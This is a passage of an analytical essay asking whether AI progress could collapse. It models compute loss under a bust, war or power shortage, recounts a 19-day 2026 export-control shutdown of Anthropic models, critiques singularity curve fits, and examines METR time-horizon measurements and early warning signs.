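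Other rates give a less reassuring result. The previous section mentioned estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. The lower figure may suit a bust better, since companies would be training smaller models. The rate at which chips are retired is more of a guess. The table below uses rates of a fifth and a third a year, which correspond to average chip lives of five and three years, and keeps the assumption that progress is proportional to the chips left.

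| Efficiency gain per year with all chips | Chips retiring each year | Effective compute after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | A fifth | 3.3 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| 1.5-fold | A fifth | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 2.5-fold | A third | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.5-fold | A third | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

In the last row, effective compute is below its starting level after two years and more than 60% below it after five. That would be a collapse, so the reassuring figure of 2.56 depends heavily on its assumptions.

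Several of these assumptions are too pessimistic, though. Researchers with fewer chips would choose their experiments more carefully, so progress would probably slow by less than the stock of chips shrinks. The retirement rate would also drop. Owners often retire a working chip because a newer one does the same job with less electricity, and they would keep their old chips if they couldn't afford new ones.

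The least realistic assumption is that nobody buys any chips. Chip sales could fall severely while the number of chips in use stayed stable. Suppose that in the last year of the boom companies bought chips equal to 40% of their stock and retired 20%. If orders then halved, they would replace the chips being retired, and the stock would stay level. If orders fell by 45%, as Symbolics' product revenue did, the stock would still grow slightly. If they fell by three quarters and stayed there, the stock would shrink towards half its former size, but 82% would be left after two years.

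The chips available for research could fall by a larger percentage than the total, because developers also use chips to serve customers. Suppose a company uses half its chips for each purpose and loses 36% of them in two years. If its customers still need as many chips as before, the share left for research falls from 50% of the original stock to 14%. But if efficiency doubles every year and customers use AI no more than before, serving them takes only 12.5% of the original stock, and research has slightly more chips than it started with. Strong demand would therefore leave fewer chips for research than weak demand would, unless the extra revenue paid for more chips.

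The company could still train large models, but it would take longer. With 64% of its chips, a training run that used to take four months would take a little over six. This would delay new models, as well as methods that help only at a large scale.

### What a bust would leave behind

An AI developer can fail without its models being lost. Lawyers and creditors would treat the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, as an asset to sell. Models that anyone can download have copies in many places, and anyone with enough computing power can run them. Published methods also remain available after the companies that discovered them are gone.

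Know-how is easier to lose, as the fate of Symbolics suggests. The company cut its workforce from more than 1,000 to slightly over 400 by 1988. When a team like that breaks up, some of what its members knew about making the system work has never been written down, and their successors might need months or years to relearn it. In AI today, the knowledge most likely to be lost this way includes unpublished training methods and ways to keep very large training runs from failing. But staff who leave one company usually take their skills to another, so much of this knowledge would be lost only if many of them left the field for good.

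A bust would probably reduce people's access to AI more than it would reduce what AI can do. Investors now subsidize some AI services. If that support ended, prices could rise or free services could disappear, and many people would have to use a weaker model. Running costs would eventually fall enough to make the best model affordable again, so the ability available to these people would collapse and then recover.

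### War, lost supply and power shortages

Unlike a bust, a physical shock can remove working chips as well as new orders. Suppose a war destroys half the world's AI chips and stops the production of new ones, and a fifth of the surviving chips retire each year. If software efficiency keeps doubling every year, effective compute falls to 0.5 times its pre-war level but recovers in less than two years, reaching 0.8 times that level after one year and 1.28 times after two.

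If progress is instead proportional to the remaining chips, effective compute climbs only from 0.5 to about 0.6 in two years, stays there for roughly another year and then declines. It doesn't recover until factories start making chips again. So whether software alone can repair such a loss depends on how much computing power research needs, which the estimates in the previous section leave open.

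Chip production is vulnerable because most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan. If those factories were lost but data centres were undamaged, the result would resemble the example with no purchases, except that companies could not end it just by raising money. They would need new factories, which take years to build, and workers with skills that are hard to teach in writing. Some of those skills could be lost if production stopped for ten years or more.

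A power shortage would be easier to reverse, because most chips would work again once the electricity returned. Operators could also choose which chips to keep running. One copy of a leading model needs only a small part of a large data centre, so someone could still use it even in a severe shortage. The shortage would mainly reduce the number of users and slow research.

None of these shocks would easily destroy the best systems' capabilities altogether. That would require losing or deleting every copy of their weights, or losing all the hardware that can run them, and being unable to train replacements. A global catastrophe might cause this, much as in Vinge's Wheel of Time. Recovery would then depend on rebuilding industry, which models of AI investment barely cover.

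### Nineteen days in June 2026

A government can also withdraw a model without destroying anything. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest and most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) explains that the order in practice shut both models down worldwide, because Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users. Lawfare describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

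The government had acted on a claim that users could get round the safeguards. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, people could do the same with other models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) raised doubts about whether export law gives the government this power.

About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain* reported. Both models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article. The ability available to most users fell to that of the next-best model for 19 days. Technical ability never fell, because the weights of both models still existed and Anthropic did not need to retrain them. The loss of access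 was too short to count as a collapse.

A longer order could have slowed progress too. Just Security pointed out that the order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, and Lutnick's letter had to restore access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Researchers who cannot use their company's best model lose a tool that speeds up their work on the next one. An industry source told Axios for *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that foreign customers would also find it harder to commit to American AI. If many stayed away, a legal shock to access would reduce revenue and therefore the money for new chips.

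Downloadable models are much harder to withdraw. A government can forbid people to use one, but it cannot recall copies already on computers in other countries. Anthropic's models were easy to switch off because users reached them through the company's own service, which also made them easy to restore.

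## What measurements would show such a pattern?

Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models was clearly too short to count as a collapse, but people could disagree about longer falls, and anyone who chooses a threshold after seeing the data can get the answer they want. A fair test therefore requires choosing in advance what to measure, and how far and for how long it must fall to count as a collapse.

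Suppose a collapse is defined as a drop to less than half the peak that lasts for a year. Private investment in AI fell by about a third between 2021 and 2023, and Symbolics lost 45% of its product revenue in the 1980s, so neither would count. Both falls would be large enough if the threshold were a drop of a quarter. The required drop has to be larger than the measurement error, and the required duration has to be longer than the time between measurements.

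Charts of AI progress usually show the best model released so far, so the line cannot fall even if that model is no longer available. To detect a fall in the ability people can use, someone would have to keep testing the models currently available, for example by recording each month the hardest task that a subscriber can complete for a fixed price. That figure would stay level during a plateau or a pause between stacked S-curves, but would drop in a collapse.

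A model of repeated collapse usually has more adjustable constants than an exponential curve, so it will usually fit past data better even if it is wrong. A fairer test is to fit both curves to data up to some date, keep the constants fixed, and check which one predicts later data better. Several well-known growth curves have done badly on this test.

### A doomsday that has passed

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with a curve that reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. Sandberg gives the general form as C/(T − t), where t is the present date, T is the date of the singularity and C is a constant. The table compares actual population with a curve of this form that reaches infinity on the same date and passes through 3 billion in 1960.

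| Year | World population, billions | Hyperbola, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 1987 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 2022 | 8 | 41 |

Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970 and then slowed, but a hyperbola's growth rate keeps rising. The curve stopped matching the growth rate in the early 1970s but still matched the population in 1987. A change of regime can appear in growth rates many years before it appears in levels, although only levels can show a collapse.

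### Oscillations that speed up

Forty years later, Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, added oscillations to a curve of this kind. Slightly rearranged, their formula is

p = A + B × T^(−m) × (1 + c × cos(ω × ln T + φ))

Here p is world population and T is now the number of years left until the singularity. B × T^(−m) is the accelerating trend. In the best fit, m is 1.4, so population multiplies by 2.6 each time the remaining time halves. The cosine adds waves whose size is a fraction c of the trend, about 8%. ω sets how quickly the waves follow one another, φ sets where they start, and A is close to zero. Because the cosine depends on the logarithm of T, the remaining time shrinks by the same factor, about 2.7, during each wave. Three successive waves might last 340, 126 and 46 years.

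The best fit to data from the year 0 to 1998 put the singularity in 2056. After repeating the fit with some of the earliest or latest points removed, Johansen and Sornette estimated 2052, plus or minus ten years. A more elaborate version, fitted to the Dow Jones share index since 1790, gave 2053. They interpreted the date as the time of an abrupt change of regime, which could mean a severe recession or a shift to a society that values knowledge over material growth.

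However, the fitted population never falls. With the published constants, the waves slow its growth by at most about 35%, so any collapse comes from how the curve is interpreted.

The date is also less certain than the range suggests. Johansen and Sornette call direct fits of the basic curve "highly degenerate", meaning that many different curves fit almost equally well. Their second-best fit with waves gave 2079, and the curve without waves gave 2078, both outside the range. When they stopped the data in 1970, they got a clearly different fit, which they left out when calculating the range. Their selection of fits also partly produced the agreement with the share index, because they accepted only fits whose ω was between 4.5 and 9, and rejected most of the others.

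Adding the waves cut the error to about a quarter, but that error was measured on the same data they used for fitting. The formula fits later data much worse. With the rounded constants, it gives a population of about 14 billion in 2026, when the actual figure is about 8.3 billion. Continuing the average growth rate of 1987 to 1999 gives 9.0 billion. They also forecast that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they warned that forecasts close to the singularity are unreliable. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600 and first closed above 40,000 in May 2024.

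Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth was slowing. They argued that real systems smooth out a singularity, so a slowdown some 80 years before the predicted date was a sign that the transition had begun. That may be true of singularities in physics, but if both acceleration and slowdown support the theory, population growth can hardly count against it.

Laurent Nottale and colleagues found that 14 economic crises, from the Neolithic to 1975, came at shrinking intervals that converge on about 2080. Continuing their pattern puts the next two crises at around 2000 and 2020. The dot-com crash and the pandemic could count as matches, but the pattern misses the 2008 financial crisis. Without a rule for what counts as a crisis, these events can't settle whether the pattern holds. Sandberg warns that lists of historical turning points are easy to cherry-pick and overrepresent recent events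 because people remember those better.

### Growth in steps, without collapses

The economist Robin Hanson fitted a different curve to estimates of world output over the last two million years. As Sandberg describes it, the curve combines three exponential modes, which roughly match the eras of hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first era, every 909 in the second and every 6.3 in the third. Each switch between modes was quick, and the curve includes no collapses. A hyperbola fitted the data less well.

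Hanson's result doesn't rule out past collapses in output, because estimates for the distant past are so far apart in time that a fall and recovery lasting a century could go undetected. Even the fall in population around the Black Death was only about 9%, which is tiny compared with growth over two million years.

The same estimates can also suggest a singularity. Johansen and Sornette report that when Hanson plotted output against the time left until 2050, he got a fairly straight line with waves at the changes of mode. Two curves can therefore fit the past about equally well but give completely different forecasts for the next 30 years.

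### How fast AI is improving

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress in AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR calculated it until this year. Software engineers attempted 228 tasks, typically with about four engineers per task, and METR used the average time of those who succeeded as the task's length. AI models then tried the same tasks several times. For each model, METR fitted a curve that shows how the chance of success drops as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

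Kinniment and colleagues report that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days), which is tenfold growth a year. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave longer doubling times of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but that had not happened by November.

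The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model scored about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the forecast had been much too low. But the model could already do most of METR's tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for its score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wide enough that a model only half as capable could have got the same score. In November, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although it had added harder tasks in the meantime.

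Errors in the human completion times affect all models similarly, so they matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it had no valid measurement. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A fall in the horizon measured on a fixed set of tasks would therefore be better evidence than a comparison between different sets.

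Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The relationship between length and difficulty may be similarly uneven for longer tasks. If AI reached a range in which difficulty rises steeply with length, its time horizon would appear to plateau even if its ability kept growing steadily.

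Finally, most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Performance in everyday work may also be far lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses company data to estimate the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, whereas an extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours. Real requests can be vague or impossible, which may explain part of the gap. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure still grew from June to October, but much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

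### A delay is not a fall

When growth is this fast, a short pause can look dramatic on a chart. The table starts from a time horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months. It compares uninterrupted growth with a six-month halt and with a six-month fall, each followed by growth at the old pace.

| Months from the start | No interruption | Halt | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
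| 6 | 86 | 27 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 272 | 86 | 27 |
| 18 | 864 | 272 | 86 |

The halt delays progress by six months and leaves the time horizon a factor of about 3.2 below the trend. The gap stays that size for as long as growth continues at the old pace, but users never lose any ability they had. In the last column, the time horizon itself falls by a factor of 3.2 and takes another six months to regain its old level. Anyone who measured it only once a year would find 27 hours both times and mistake the fall for a year-long halt.

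### Has anything declined for long?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a second measure of AI ability. It covers more kinds of task than METR's measure, but its points don't correspond to anything familiar, such as hours of work. The table lists it with the other series discussed so far.

| Quantity | Recent change | Sustained decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | From about 1 hour to up to 27, March 2025 to November 2026 | No |
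| Epoch's index, Anthropic's public models | Up 16 points over the period that its engineers described | No |
| Spending on data centres and chips | Four American companies plan $720–740 billion for 2026 | No |
| Private investment in AI | Down about a third, 2021 to 2023 | Yes, but moderate and before the present boom |
| New debt of AI companies | Down 80%, June to September 2026 | Too early to tell |
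| Active research ideas | Bending down since 2022, according to Lu and colleagues | Too uncertain to tell |

Spending on this scale makes it very unlikely that the stock of chips is shrinking, even though some chips do not yet have the electricity to run. So neither ability nor computing power shows a sustained decline, and the clearest declines are financial.

Progress may be accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), ability is growing about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most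 informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the published scores and found that they also fit a single jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump would suggest one new S-curve on top of the old ones, and the next gain of that size might need another new method.

### Why smooth growth is weak reassurance

In several of the models that collapse, growth looks almost perfectly exponential until shortly before the peak, so there can be very little warning. The next table illustrates this with the stepwise logistic equation from the second section, using a carrying capacity of 100, a growth rate of 2.8 per step and a starting level of 0.1.

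| Step | Level | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 3.76 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 64 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 129 | 2.01 |
| 7 | 26 | 0.20 |

An exponential model would multiply the level by 3.8 at every step. Through step 4, it predicts each new level to within about 4%, and it would probably do better in a statistical test because it needs no carrying capacity. By step 7, the level has dropped by four fifths from its peak. If the measurements were as noisy as a single time-horizon estimate, even the slowdown at step 5 would be impossible to see.

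A collapse model can be correct and still perform no better than an exponential model before the first collapse. Failing to do better so far doesn't refute the model, but nobody has evidence for it yet either. One collapse wouldn't be enough to confirm it, since an outside shock could be the cause. Testing whether busts grow or come closer together takes at least three busts, and AI has had two winters at most.

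### Early signs

Each mechanism should leave different traces before a fall, although most of the traces have other possible causes.

| Mechanism | Early sign | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Supply overshoots demand | Idle chips and falling rental prices while companies keep building | Better chips make old ones cheaper |
| Ideas or data run short | Smaller gains in ability per doubling of computing power | The tests have become too easy |
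| Rounds of AI improving AI get slower | Longer gaps between generations of models | Companies hold back finished models |
| The market cycle is unstable | Each bust is deeper than the last | Separate shocks of different sizes |

Chips can sit idle because there is too little electricity or too few customers, and rental prices help show which. An electricity shortage makes working chips scarce, so rents should rise, whereas a lack of customers should push rents down. Rents normally fall as a chip ages, so the worrying case is a fall much faster than the chip's owners expected when they took out their loans.

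The order of events also helps identify the cause of a downturn. In Roman and Bertolotti's market model, sales start falling first, then investment, then supply. If lenders lose confidence for a reason other than falling sales, investment can fall while sales are still rising. Late 2026 looks more like a loss of confidence, since AI companies issued much less debt while their revenue kept growing fast.

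Smaller gains per unit of computing power and longer generation times point to slower progress or a plateau. They would precede a collapse only if they led investors to withdraw. Generation times don't yet look long. According to Cotra, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, though the two releases may not be two full rounds of AI improving AI.

A system close to instability also takes longer to settle after small shocks. In the stepwise logistic model, a small deviation from the carrying capacity shrinks to less than a tenth of its original size within four steps if the growth rate is 1.5 per step, but takes 22 steps if the rate is 1.9. Persistent swings begin at a rate of 2. Chip prices or orders taking longer to settle after each disturbance would be a warning. However, this sign appears only near the carrying capacity, and spending on AI is still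 rising too steeply to tell where it would level off.
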